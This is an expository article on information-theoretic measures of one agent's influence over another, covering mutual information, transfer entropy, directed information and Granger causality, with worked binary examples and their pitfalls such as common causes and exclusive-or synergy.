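# Information-theoretic measures of one agent's influence over another

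## What it means to measure influence in bits

Information-theoretic measures of influence express, in bits, how far one agent's behaviour depends on another's. They come from information theory, the mathematics of communication that the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Biologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have since applied them to animals, people and programs. The same formulas work on anything an observer can record as a series of symbols, such as the turns of a fish or the moves of a game-playing program. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026), a study of influence between communicators, recommends the approach because it doesn't require guessing beforehand how the agents work. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) adds that the measures detect nonlinear relationships that a correlation coefficient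 misses, and that a common unit makes results easier to compare across tasks and subjects.

A measurement in bits gives little detail about how two variables are related. If two neurons share 0.05 bits of information, their activities are related to some extent, but the figure doesn't show even whether one excites or inhibits the other. Measuring influence between agents is harder still, because influence is a causal relation and bits describe a statistical one.

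### Agents, policies and trajectories

An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as an animal, a person, a robot, or a piece of software. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. The policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of action $a$ after history $h$, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. When agents act step by step in a shared environment, the record of what they observed and did is called a trajectory. In the examples below, two agents, A and B, each choose between two actions, 0 and 1, so the record of their actions is a pair of binary strings. $A_t$ is A's action at step $t$, and $B_{t+1}$ is B's action one step later.

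The influence of A on B lies in B's policy, which is how B would respond to each thing A might do, including in histories that never occur. Influence is hard to measure mostly because an outside observer usually has only the trajectory, which records what actually happened.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, looked for a measure of how uncertain an outcome is when one knows only the probabilities. He required, among other things, that it grow with the number of equally likely outcomes and that it add up correctly when one splits a choice into two successive choices. Only one formula satisfies his conditions, apart from the choice of unit. It is the entropy:

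$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, a word that Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Timme and Lapish suggest thinking of entropy as the average number of yes/no questions needed to find out the outcome, and one of Shannon's examples shows how this can come to a fraction. A source emits four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Ask first whether it was the commonest letter, then, if not, whether it was the next commonest, and so on, and the average is 1.75 questions, which is exactly the entropy. (For a single biased coin the picture is looser. One question always settles the toss, and the saving appears only when one asks about long runs of tosses together.)

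Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y \mid X)$, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. Timme and Lapish give the example of two "magically linked" coins, each fair on its own, that agree on 80% of tosses. Seeing one coin leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the other, so the two share 0.28 bits.

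That is lower than agreement four times in five might suggest, because coins can also agree by chance. Shannon gave the example of a noisy telegraph line that carries 1,000 fair binary symbols a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The line transmits 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. Simply subtracting the errors would also give 500 bits a second for a line whose output had nothing to do with its input, since half the symbols would still be right by luck. Similarly, if a leader has two equally likely actions and a follower matches them half the time, the leader's measured influence is zero.

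Mutual information is symmetric. $X$ gives exactly as much information about $Y$ as $Y$ gives about $X$, so the number alone cannot show who leads. It also doesn't distinguish copying from opposing. If B does the opposite of A nine times in ten, it shares as much information with A as it would by copying A nine times in ten. Mutual information ignores stakes as well. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and a bit counts the same whether B is choosing a path round a puddle or deciding whether to evacuate a building.

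The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In the study of influence, $P$ is typically B's distribution over actions for someone who knows what A did, and $Q$ is the same distribution for someone who does not. If B plays 1 with probability 0.9 after A plays 1, and with probability 0.5 overall, the divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is 0.531 bits. The divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is 0.737 bits, and this asymmetry is one reason *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) puts the word "distance" in quotation marks when describing the quantity. The divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is infinite if some action has positive probability under $P$ but zero probability under $Q$.

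Mutual information is an average of such divergences, one for each action A might take, weighted by how often A takes it:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_a p(a)\, D\big(P(B \mid a)\,\|\,P(B)\big)$$

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) treats each term as the causal effect of that particular action, assuming that no third factor drives both variables. The average can hide the large effect of a rare action. Suppose B copies A with probability 0.9, and A plays 1 on only one step in ten. The divergence is 1.79 bits when A plays 1 and 0.04 bits when A plays 0, so the weighted average is only 0.21 bits. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Jaques and colleagues, builds a training reward from these per-action terms, partly because this makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions had the effect.

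The last of the basic quantities is conditional mutual information, the information two variables share for someone who already knows a third:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y,Z)$$

Transfer entropy, the most widely used measure of influence between time series, is a conditional mutual information in which $Z$ is the follower's own past. Conditioning on $Z$ removes information about $Y$ that $X$ and $Z$ both carry, but it also adds synergy, the information that $X$ and $Z$ give only when known together. The result can therefore be smaller or larger than the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ alone. Timme and Lapish illustrate a decrease with three coins that always land alike: any two share 1 bit, but they share 0 bits once the third is known. An increase occurs with two independent fair coins and a third that shows heads whenever at least one of them does. The first two share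 no information on their own, but they share 0.19 bits once the third is known. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, give the extreme case, in which one variable records whether two fair coin tosses differ. Neither toss alone carries any information about that variable, but given one toss, the other carries the full bit.

### Three questions about two agents

People who ask how much A influences B may mean any of three things.

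Anyone with a long enough recorded trajectory can test whether A's behaviour predicts B's, for example by estimating the mutual information between them.

*Would B act differently if someone made A act differently?* This is a question about effect, and answering it requires intervention, which means setting A's action from outside instead of observing what A chose. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguished prediction from effect because they found the two "somewhat tangled" in the literature. Researchers had used measures of prediction to infer causes and had sometimes equated the two. Prediction and effect usually diverge because of a common cause. Kathpalia and Nagaraj (2019), in *Measuring Causality*, give the example of fans and ice cream, whose sales rise and fall together because both depend on the temperature. Taking fans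 off the market would not make anyone eat less ice cream. In work on agents that learn to communicate, *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) measures effect directly by changing the message one agent sends and recording how the other's action probabilities shift.

Potential influence is how much A could change B's behaviour if it tried, regardless of what A actually does. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes it from "factual" influence, which depends on how the cause normally varies. The paper identifies potential influence with channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any pattern of inputs could produce. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (2016) gives the example of a city where smoking has little factual influence on lung cancer but very high potential influence, as would happen if hardly anybody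 there smoked. Empowerment, a measure of how much an agent could affect what it later observes, is also a kind of potential influence. Computing it means finding the pattern of actions that would have the greatest effect, but the agent need not follow that pattern. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximizing policy as "a device for scoring the state", not a forecast of what the human will do.

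Researchers disagree about whether "influence" should mean factual or potential influence. Janzing and colleagues prefer factual influence because capacity gives weight to inputs that rarely or never occur, whose effects an analyst with sparse data will estimate badly. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* uses potential influence because a factual measure overlooks rare causes with strong effects. The choice depends on the purpose. Factual influence is the right quantity for explaining what happened in a group last week, while potential influence matters more for deciding whether it is safe to leave an agent in a certain position.

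### Three cases

Three small examples, which later sections reuse, show how these questions differ. In each, A and B act once per step, and we measure the mutual information between A's action and B's next action.

In **command**, A tosses a fair coin at every step and plays the result. B copies A's last action with probability 0.9 and otherwise plays the opposite.

In **shared signal**, a fair coin sets a public signal at every step, and A displays it. B ignores A and watches the signal. With probability 0.9, B plays what the signal showed one step earlier; otherwise, B plays the opposite.

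In **unused command**, B has the same policy as in command and would copy whatever A did with probability 0.9, but A plays 1 at every step.

For command, the arithmetic is Shannon's telegraph line with 10% errors in place of 1%. B plays 0 and 1 equally often, so $H(B_{t+1}) = 1$ bit. Once A's action is known, B's is a coin weighted 0.9 to 0.1, with an entropy of 0.469 bits. The difference is

$$I(A_t;B_{t+1}) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531 \text{ bits}$$

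The same calculation applies to shared signal. A's action equals the signal and B matches the signal nine times in ten, so B matches A's last action nine times in ten, and the mutual information is again 0.531 bits. In unused command, B plays 1 on 90% of steps, so the entropy of its action is 0.469 bits. An observer learns nothing new from seeing that A played 1, so all 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.

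| Case | A's action | B's next action | Mutual information | Can A change what B does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | fair coin | copies A, 90% | 0.531 bits | yes |
| Shared signal | shows the public signal | copies the signal, 90% | 0.531 bits | no |
| Unused command | always 1 | would copy A, 90% | 0 bits | yes |

Every possible pair of action strings has the same probability in command as in shared signal, so an observer who records only the actions cannot tell the two apart, with any statistic or any amount of data. *Identification of complex network topologies through delayed mutual information* (2020) uses this quantity, the mutual information between one agent's vote and another's later vote, to measure the first agent's influence. Applied to shared signal, the formula would assign A 0.531 bits of influence over an agent that ignores A. The same figure is a fair measure of A's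 effect in command. Janzing and colleagues require causal strength to equal mutual information when the only connection between two variables is an arrow from one to the other.

Recording the signal as well does not help much. Given the signal, A and B share 0 bits, but the result would also be 0 if A copied the signal and B copied A, because A's action would carry no information beyond the signal. Janzing and colleagues raise this as a general objection to conditional mutual information. When one variable is an exact copy of another, conditioning on the original reduces the copy's measured influence to zero, however strong its actual influence is. Taking over A's action and choosing it at random does distinguish the cases. B will then match A on 90% of steps in the command case and on 50% in the shared signal case.

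Mutual information understates an agent's influence when the agent could direct another but rarely does. It can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so an agent that never varies its behaviour scores 0, however strongly the other would respond to a change. The score is also low when the agent varies its behaviour only occasionally. With B's policy held fixed, A shares 0.531 bits with B if it chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, 0.21 if it plays the less common action one time in ten, and 0.025 if it does so one time in a hundred. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019) reports this problem in trained agents that exchange messages. The agents used a few messages far more often than the rest, so an estimate based on the sender's normal habits could wrongly suggest that the receiver was not listening. The paper addressed this by feeding the receiver all messages equally often.

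An observer of unused command has no such option. B plays 1 on nine steps out of ten, but a B that habitually played 1 without any influence from A would produce the same record. To define causal strength, Janzing and colleagues assume that one knows how an effect responds even to values of its causes that never occur. They concede that nobody can learn those responses from observational data.

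## Transfer entropy and directed information

An observer who cannot intervene can still use the order of events. What B did yesterday cannot depend on what A does today, so any influence between A's earlier actions and B's later ones must run from A to B. Transfer entropy and directed information both rely on this. They also account for agents' habits, which the three cases above left out. An agent's own past often predicts its next action better than anyone else's behaviour does.

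### Delayed mutual information and shared history

The simplest measure that uses time is the time-delayed mutual information $I(A_t;B_{t+\tau})$, which measures the dependence between A's action and B's action $\tau$ steps later. The figures for command, shared signal and unused command used $\tau=1$. Unlike ordinary mutual information, time-delayed mutual information can differ between directions. In the command case, it is 0.531 bits from A to B and 0 from B to A, because A's next coin toss is independent of B's last action.

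Delayed mutual information can suggest influence where there is none if the target's past actions predict its future ones. In a fourth case, **persistent B**, B ignores A and repeats its own last action with probability 0.9, otherwise switching. A copies whatever B did one step earlier. A's action at step $t$ is then B's action at step $t-1$, which agrees with B's action at step $t+1$ on 82% of steps, since B has either repeated itself twice or switched twice. The delayed mutual information from A to B is therefore 0.32 bits, even though A has no effect on B. *Unravelling the Flow of Information in a Nonequilibrium Process* (2025) attributes this problem to the measure's baseline. Delayed mutual information compares a forecast of the target that uses the source with one that uses no data, so it counts information available from the target's own history as the source's contribution.

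Schreiber's *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) gives a starker example. It simulates a chain of 100 sites, each of which updates from its own value and that of one neighbour, so information can travel in only one direction. At one coupling strength, the whole chain settles into a regular alternation. Knowing one site's state is then enough to know its neighbour's, so the delayed mutual information is 1 bit even though the sites neither produce nor exchange any information. Other researchers had used the delay at which this quantity peaks to calculate how fast information moves through such systems, but Schreiber had already found an example in which this method implied communication faster than light.

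### Conditioning on the target's own past

Schreiber's remedy was to compare two forecasts that both use the target's history. Transfer entropy from a source $X$ to a target $Y$ is

$$T(X\to Y) = I(Y_t\,;X_{\text{past}}\mid Y_{\text{past}}) = H(Y_t\mid Y_{\text{past}}) - H(Y_t\mid Y_{\text{past}},X_{\text{past}})$$

Here $Y_t$ is the target's next step, and the two pasts are everything the source and target did before it. The first entropy is the uncertainty about $Y_t$ given only the target's past, and the second is the uncertainty given both pasts. Schreiber derived the same quantity as an average KL divergence between the forecasts of $Y_t$ made with and without the source's past, so it is related to the per-action divergences described earlier.

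For persistent B, the transfer entropy from A to B is 0, because B's last action already provides everything that can help predict its next one, and A's copy adds nothing. The transfer entropy from B to A is 0.469 bits. A forecaster who watches B knows A's next action exactly, while one who watches only A knows just the B action before the one A will copy next, and so has 0.469 bits of uncertainty.

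| Case | Delayed mutual information, A to B | Transfer entropy, A to B | Transfer entropy, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0 |
| Shared signal | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0 |
| Unused command | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistent B | 0.320 bits | 0 | 0.469 bits |

Conditioning on B's past makes no difference in the three original cases, because B's past does not help predict B's next action in any of them, so there is no habit to remove. In the shared signal case, conditioning does not remove the effect of the common cause, because that cause is not part of either agent's past.

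In Schreiber's chain, transfer entropy fell to zero in the alternating state, and it stayed consistent with zero against the direction of coupling at every coupling strength. He also built a chain with the opposite problem, in which a neighbour's state mattered only in combination with the site's own. Delayed mutual information was therefore zero in both directions, while transfer entropy rose with the coupling. His one real-world example was a recording of the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with apnoea. Delayed mutual information was nearly the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a wide range of measurement scales. This fits the observation that the patient breathed in bursts when the heart rate crossed some threshold. Schreiber added that both signals might be responding to a common external trigger.

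### Directed information

The idea is older than its name. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (Amblard and Michel, 2012) traces it to Hans Marko, a German professor of communication who worked on it in the 1960s and early 1970s. Shannon's basic theory has a sender and a receiver, but Marko wanted a theory of dialogue, in which each party produces its own symbols while receiving the other's. He defined a party's "free information" as the uncertainty about its next symbol that remains given both parties' pasts. He defined "directed transinformation" as the uncertainty that remains given the party's own past but is removed by the other party's past. Directed transinformation is transfer entropy with unlimited history. In command, of B's 1 bit per step, 0.531 bits come from A and 0.469 bits are free.

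Marko applied the theory to two monkeys by analysing the sequence of their actions. He found two patterns, which he named dictator and hero (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026, *Directed Information*). In the dictator pattern, one monkey generates more free information than the other and transmits more than it receives. In the hero pattern, both generate about the same amount of free information, but one has the stronger influence.

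James Massey gave the theory its present form in 1990, for communication channels with feedback, where the sender learns what the receiver got. Feedback makes mutual information a poor guide to how much the sender conveyed, because the sender's later symbols may simply repeat what came back. Massey replaced it with directed information. Writing $X_{1:i}$ for the first $i$ elements of a sequence,

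$$I(X_{1:n}\to Y_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_{1:i}\,;Y_i\mid Y_{1:i-1})$$

Each term is the information that the source up to the current step carries about the target's current element, given the target's past. The mutual information between the two sequences expands the same way, but with all of $X_{1:n}$ in every term, so it also counts the information that the source's later elements carry about the target's earlier ones.

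The terms are almost transfer entropies. Transfer entropy stops at the source's previous step, $X_{i-1}$, whereas directed information goes up to $X_i$, so each term splits in two:

$$I(X_{1:i}\,;Y_i\mid Y_{1:i-1}) = T_i(X\to Y) + I(X_i\,;Y_i\mid X_{1:i-1},Y_{1:i-1})$$

Here $T_i$ is the transfer entropy at step $i$ with full histories. The remainder, which Amblard and Michel call the instantaneous information exchange, is the information that the two agents' simultaneous actions share given their pasts. When it is zero, directed information is the sum of the transfer entropies at each step. Over 100 steps of command, A's directed information to B is 99 × 0.531, or about 52.6 bits, because nothing precedes B's first action.

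Tsur and colleagues describe a result that interprets these bits in terms of gambling. If a gambler bets repeatedly on the next element of one sequence while watching another, the directed information per step is how much watching the second sequence can raise the growth rate of the gambler's wealth. In the command case, watching A would let someone betting on B's actions multiply their money by an extra factor of about 1.44 per bet in the long run. The gain would be the same in the shared signal case, where A has no effect on B.

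### The conservation law

Massey also found how the flows in the two directions add up:

$$I(X_{1:n};Y_{1:n}) = I(X_{1:n}\to Y_{1:n}) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(Y_{1:i-1}\,;X_i\mid X_{1:i-1})$$

The sum on the right is the directed information from $Y$ back to $X$, delayed by one step so that it uses only the values of $Y$ before $X_i$. Amblard and Michel call the two parts feedforward and feedback. The directed information from $X$ to $Y$ equals the mutual information if there is no feedback and is smaller otherwise.

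The law follows from putting the actions in the order $X_1, Y_1, X_2, Y_2$ and so on. The probability of the whole record is then the product of each action's probability given everything before it. Mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio of this product to the product of the two sequences' separate probabilities. In this average, the factors for $Y$'s actions divided by the probability of $Y$'s sequence alone give the flow from $X$ to $Y$, and the corresponding ratio for $X$ gives the return flow. The return flow must be delayed because $X_i$ comes before $Y_i$ in this order. Adding two undelayed directed informations would count the instantaneous exchange twice.

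Suppose A and B take two turns each, in the order $A_1, B_1, A_2, B_2$. A chooses $A_1$ by flipping a fair coin. On each of its turns, B copies A's latest action with probability 0.9. On its second turn, A copies $B_1$ with probability 0.8.

- From A to B, the first reply contributes $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. For the second reply, a forecaster who knows only $B_1$ guesses $B_2$ correctly 74% of the time and so has 0.827 bits of uncertainty. Seeing A's actions cuts this to 0.469, a gain of 0.358. The total is 0.889 bits.
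- From B to A, only $A_2$ can respond to anything. A forecaster who knows $A_1$ has 0.827 bits of uncertainty about $A_2$, and one who also knows $B_1$ has 0.722. The flow is 0.105 bits.

Together they make 0.994 bits, which is also what the mutual information between the two pairs of actions comes to when calculated directly.

Tsur and colleagues show that, if no outside factor drives the two sequences, the return flow also equals the average gap between observing all of A's actions and imposing them. An observer who sees $A_2$ learns something about $B_1$, because A was copying B, but one who forces $A_2$ to a value learns nothing, because $B_1$ has already happened. The difference averages 0.105 bits in this example.

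That figure also seems too low for an agent that copies B's action four times in five. Without conditioning, $B_1$ and $A_2$ share 0.278 bits. Conditioning on $A_1$ removes most of this because A's first action already predicts its second. But A has no tendency to repeat itself. Its first action predicts its second only because B copies the first and A then copies B. Conditioning correctly showed that A had no influence in the persistent-B example, but here it discards information that did pass through B. If both agents copied perfectly, the measured influence would be 1 bit at B's first reply and zero at every later step, even though they kept copying each other.

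### Three or more agents

In a larger group, A's apparent influence on B may run through someone else. Gerhard Kramer extended Massey's theory to such networks in 1998 with the idea of causal conditioning, which means conditioning on another sequence only up to the present step. With a third agent $Z$,

$$I(X_{1:n}\to Y_{1:n}\,\|\,Z_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_{1:i}\,;Y_i\mid Y_{1:i-1},Z_{1:i})$$

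The double bar distinguishes this from ordinary conditioning, which would use all of $Z_{1:n}$ at every step. Amblard and Michel object to ordinary conditioning because it includes routes from A to B that pass through the third agent's future. The corresponding transfer entropy, also called conditional transfer entropy or causation entropy, adds only the third agent's past to the conditioning variables.

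Suppose A tosses a coin at every step, a go-between C copies A's last action with probability 0.9, and B copies C's last action with probability 0.9. The transfer entropy from A to B is 0.32 bits. Conditioned on C's past, it is 0, because A reaches B only through C. But A still influences B indirectly. An analyst who reported only the conditioned figure for a chain of command would wrongly conclude that the person at the top influences nobody beyond the first subordinate.

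Conditioning also makes every result depend on which agents are observed. Adding C to the record lowers A's score from 0.32 bits to 0, even though A, B and C all behave as they did before.

### The equivalence with Granger causality

Economists had been testing for the same kind of dependence since the 1960s. In 1956 the mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed that one series causes another if its past improves predictions of the other, and the econometrician Clive Granger turned this into a statistical test. The usual version fits two linear regressions, one that predicts the target from its own past and a second that also uses the source's past. Granger causality is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first regression's error variance to the second's.

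Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that if all the variables are jointly Gaussian, this logarithm is exactly twice the transfer entropy in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. In bits,

$$T(X\to Y)=\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\text{error variance without } X}{\text{error variance with } X}$$

For Gaussian variables, if knowing A's past halves the variance of the errors in predicting B, the transfer entropy from A to B is half a bit. This is because the entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance, so comparing uncertainties is equivalent to comparing squared errors.

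Granger causality and transfer entropy can give different results when the variables are not Gaussian. Amblard and Michel give the example of a target driven by the square of a source that is symmetric around zero. The source affects the target, but no linear regression shows a connection, while transfer entropy would be nonzero. However, Barnett and colleagues note that nonzero Granger causality always implies nonzero transfer entropy. Discrete actions are not Gaussian, so for agents that choose between them, the equivalence explains what transfer entropy means but does not make it easier to compute.

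The linear setting also makes it possible to put a number on how much real influence conditioning throws away. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, compared Granger causality with the receiver's response to a typical fluctuation in the source, measured against the receiver's noise. They took this response from the equations that govern the system. For one source acting on one receiver,

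$$F^{GC} = F^{\text{response}}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where $F^{GC}$ is the proportional rise in the receiver's prediction error when the forecaster drops the source, and $\rho$ is the correlation between source and receiver. Suppose the response is three times the noise and the correlation is 0.8. The transfer entropy is then 0.53 bits, against 1 bit if the two had been uncorrelated. So the more closely a follower comes to resemble its leader, the less of the leader's effect the measure picks up.

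With the fitted response held fixed, as in this framework, conditioning on more variables can lower the Granger score but never raise it. In Cattafesta and colleagues' analysis of brain scans from ten people, divided into 80 regions, the score was 39.4% below the response when they conditioned on the receiving region alone, and 73.0% below when they also conditioned on all the other regions. Tightly coordinated groups present a similar problem, because each member's behaviour is largely predictable from that of the others.

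### Lag, history length and timing

All of these formulas leave some choices to the analyst, and the choices can reverse a conclusion.

The lag is the delay at which one looks for an effect. If B copied A's action from two steps back, a transfer entropy that used only A's latest action would be zero. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) therefore defines transfer entropy using the source's state $u$ steps back, while still conditioning on the target's immediate past. *Modes of Information Flow in Collective Cohesion* (2020) instead conditions on the target's state when the source acts. With longer delays, the two definitions measure different things. If A sways B at one step and B then sticks to its choice out of habit, only the second definition still registers A's influence several steps later.

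History length matters even more. Schreiber's working definition uses the last $k$ steps of the target and the last $l$ steps of the source, often with $l=1$ to save computation. A short source history misses slow effects. In the chain with the go-between, $l=1$ gives zero because A's coin takes two steps to reach B. A short target history is worse because it can show influence where there is none. Suppose B ignores A and repeats what it did two steps ago with probability 0.9, while A copies B's last action. The transfer entropy from A to B is then 0.531 bits with $k=1$, the same as for command, but 0 with $k=2$. Lizier and Prokopenko therefore recommend letting $k$ go to infinity in principle, so that no information from the target's own past is counted as transfer.

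Real datasets are seldom large enough for long histories, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length $k$, and the data needed grow with it. Lahiri, Nghe and colleagues (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of the directional influence between cellular processes*, studied how enzyme levels and growth affect each other in single *E. coli* bacteria. They had about 3,000 recordings of two to eight points each, so they could only use one-step histories. These, they point out, give an upper bound on the true value when the next values of the two processes depend only on the latest values of both. In a simulation, their estimates fell as they lengthened the history from one step to five.

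In the bacteria, the dominant direction of transfer entropy depended on the dose of the chemical that switches on the enzymes. At an intermediate dose, transfer entropy was about 0.02 bits from enzymes to growth and indistinguishable from zero in the other direction. At a high dose, it was about 0.014 bits from growth to enzymes and 0.0015 bits in reverse. At a low dose, the two directions were nearly equal, at 0.034 and 0.031 bits. Time-lagged correlations could not have revealed this near-equality.

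For short sampling intervals, the transfer entropy per step shrinks in proportion to the interval, so recordings made at different sampling rates are comparable only per second. If the interval is longer than the agents' reaction time, cause and effect fall in the same step, and how a measure treats them depends on its timing convention. Suppose someone logs command by rounds, with A's coin toss and B's reply on the same line. Transfer entropy from A to B is then 0 because it uses only A's earlier tosses, while directed information from A to B is 0.531 bits per round because it also includes the current toss. An analyst who wrongly believed that B moved first would calculate directed information from B to A and also get 0.531 bits per round. The log can't correct that mistake, so the order of moves within a round has to come from knowledge of how the agents interact.

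### Arbitrary windows of time

Directed information compares two sequences of equal length that both start at the beginning. That is awkward for anyone who wants to know, say, how a teacher's behaviour in the first month affected a pupil's in the third. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, removed the restriction with what they call generalized directed information. For source steps $a$ to $b$ and target steps $c$ to $d$,

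$$I(X_{a:b}\to Y_{c:d})=\sum_{i=\max(a,c)}^{d} I\big(Y_i\,;X_{a:m_i}\mid Y_{1:i-1},X_{1:a-1}\big)$$

Here $m_i$ is the smaller of $i$ and $b$. The sum runs through the target's window, skipping any steps before the source's window opens. At each step it includes the actions in the source's window that have already happened. If both windows cover the whole record, the formula reduces to Massey's. If the source's window opens after the target's has closed, the result is zero. In command, the flow from A's steps 1–10 to B's steps 6–15 is 6 × 0.531, or 3.19 bits, because only B's steps 6–11 respond to actions inside A's window. An analyst can also split either window into pieces and add up the results.

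The measure conditions on the target's past, as before, and also on everything the source did before its window opened. Abel and colleagues include the source's past to remove the effect of earlier events that shaped both sides. Suppose A tosses a coin at step 1 and repeats the result forever, while B observes only A's first action and repeats it forever. From step 2 onwards their actions always agree, and any two later windows have 1 bit of mutual information, although nothing A does in those windows affects B. Conditioning on $X_1$ removes this bit. With this conditioning, a similar conservation law holds, in which the flows in the two directions add up to the mutual information between the windows, given what came before them.

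Exact copying can also hide real influence under this conditioning. If B had watched A at every step and copied it faithfully, the record would have been identical and the score for the later windows would again have been 0. Abel and colleagues define empowerment as the largest value of this flow over a set of possible agents, and an agent's plasticity as the largest value over a set of possible environments.

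## When prediction is mistaken for influence

Conditioning on the target's past rules out the target's own habits as a source of false influence, but it leaves every other reason why one agent's past might help predict another's future. Transfer entropy can also miss real influence, since it can be zero for each of two agents that together determine everything a third does.

### Common causes

In the shared signal case, the transfer entropy from A to B is 0.531 bits because A's last action shows what the signal was and B follows the signal. This value correctly measures how much A's past helps forecast B's actions, but A has no effect on B.

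The result even looks like one-way leadership, since the transfer entropy from B to A is 0. The apparent direction comes entirely from timing. A displays the signal at once and B displays it a step later, so A seems to lead. If A took two steps to display the signal, B would seem to lead instead.

Conditioning on the signal reduces the figure to 0, but it also does so in **relay**, where A copies the signal perfectly and B watches only A, copying A's last action with probability 0.9. The signal, A and B have the same joint distribution in both cases, so only an experiment on A's action can distinguish them.

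A's mistakes can partly take the place of that experiment. Suppose A gets the signal wrong on one step in twenty. Given the signal, A and B then share 0.115 bits in relay, because B repeats A's mistakes, and still 0 bits in shared signal. An observer with enough data could use this difference to tell which case it was. But 0.115 bits is only about a fifth of the 0.531 bits that pass from A to B, and it shrinks as A makes fewer mistakes.

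This assumes that the observer knows about the signal and has recorded it. *Information flow and causality as rigorous notions ab initio* (Liang, 2015) lists unobserved variables, measurement noise and sampling too slowly among the known sources of spurious Granger causality.

### Coordination without influence

Agents can also match each other's actions with no signal present. Suppose that before the record begins, A and B each receive a copy of the same long list of random coin tosses. A plays the list from the start, and B plays it one step behind. A's last action then predicts B's next one perfectly, and the transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit per step, the maximum for a choice between two actions, even if neither agent can see the other. Recording the environment more thoroughly would not reveal the common cause, because it acted before the recording started. This can happen by accident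 in computer simulations if two programs start their random number generators from the same seed.

With a fixed convention, however, such as driving on the left, nobody's behavior varies, so every measure in bits is zero. With turn-taking, behavior varies, but predictably. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) describes two processes that can be pictured as drivers sharing a narrow bridge, where one crosses while the other waits, and they swap each round. The drivers might be responding to each other, each crossing if the other crossed last time. Or each might simply alternate, crossing if it waited last time, in which case they avoid each other only because they started on opposite turns. Both arrangements produce the same record, and transfer entropy is 0 for both because each driver's own past already predicts its next move. Zero is correct if the drivers merely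 alternate, but it misses their influence on each other if they are responding.

### Two exclusive-or examples

A common cause makes transfer entropy too high. James and colleagues found a separate problem that arises even when the record contains every relevant variable. Both of their examples use the exclusive-or operation, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same.

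The first example works like a lamp with a **push button**. At every step $X$ is a fair coin toss, where 1 means that someone presses the button. The lamp $Y$ changes state after a press and otherwise stays as it was:

$$Y_t = X_{t-1}\oplus Y_{t-1}$$

The lamp starts on or off with equal probability. Neither its past alone nor the presses alone help predict its next state, but together they determine it. The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is therefore 1 bit, because the uncertainty is 1 bit given the lamp's past and 0 once the forecaster also knows about the press.

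James and colleagues object that one could do the calculation in the other order. The presses alone do not reduce the uncertainty, and adding the lamp's past then removes the whole bit, so in this order the bit is attributed to $Y$. They conclude that it belongs to neither series alone, and that transfer entropy overstates the flow from $X$ by assigning all of it there. Their strict standard for "flow" requires that the information now in $Y$ be attributable solely to $X$'s past. In a looser, ordinary sense of influence, the person at the button clearly affects the lamp.

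Their second example resembles a staircase light with **two switches**, one upstairs and one downstairs. $X$ and $Y$ are independent fair coins, and they jointly set a third series:

$$Z_t = X_{t-1}\oplus Y_{t-1}$$

The transfer entropies from $X$ to $Z$ and from $Y$ to $Z$ are both 0, although the two switches together fully determine the light. To someone who sees only the upstairs switch, the light is still equally likely to be on or off. Conditioning on the other switch's past raises each transfer entropy from 0 to 1 bit. The two conditional transfer entropies add up to 2 bits, twice the entropy of the light.

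In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) tested whether this is limited to one operation by checking all 16 ways two fair binary inputs can determine a binary output. For exclusive-or and its negation, both transfer entropies are zero, although the output has one bit of entropy. For eight others, including AND and OR, the transfer entropy from each input is 0.31 bits and the output's entropy is 0.81 bits, which leaves 0.19 bits unaccounted for. The two transfer entropies add up to the output's entropy only in the remaining six, where at most one input affects the output.

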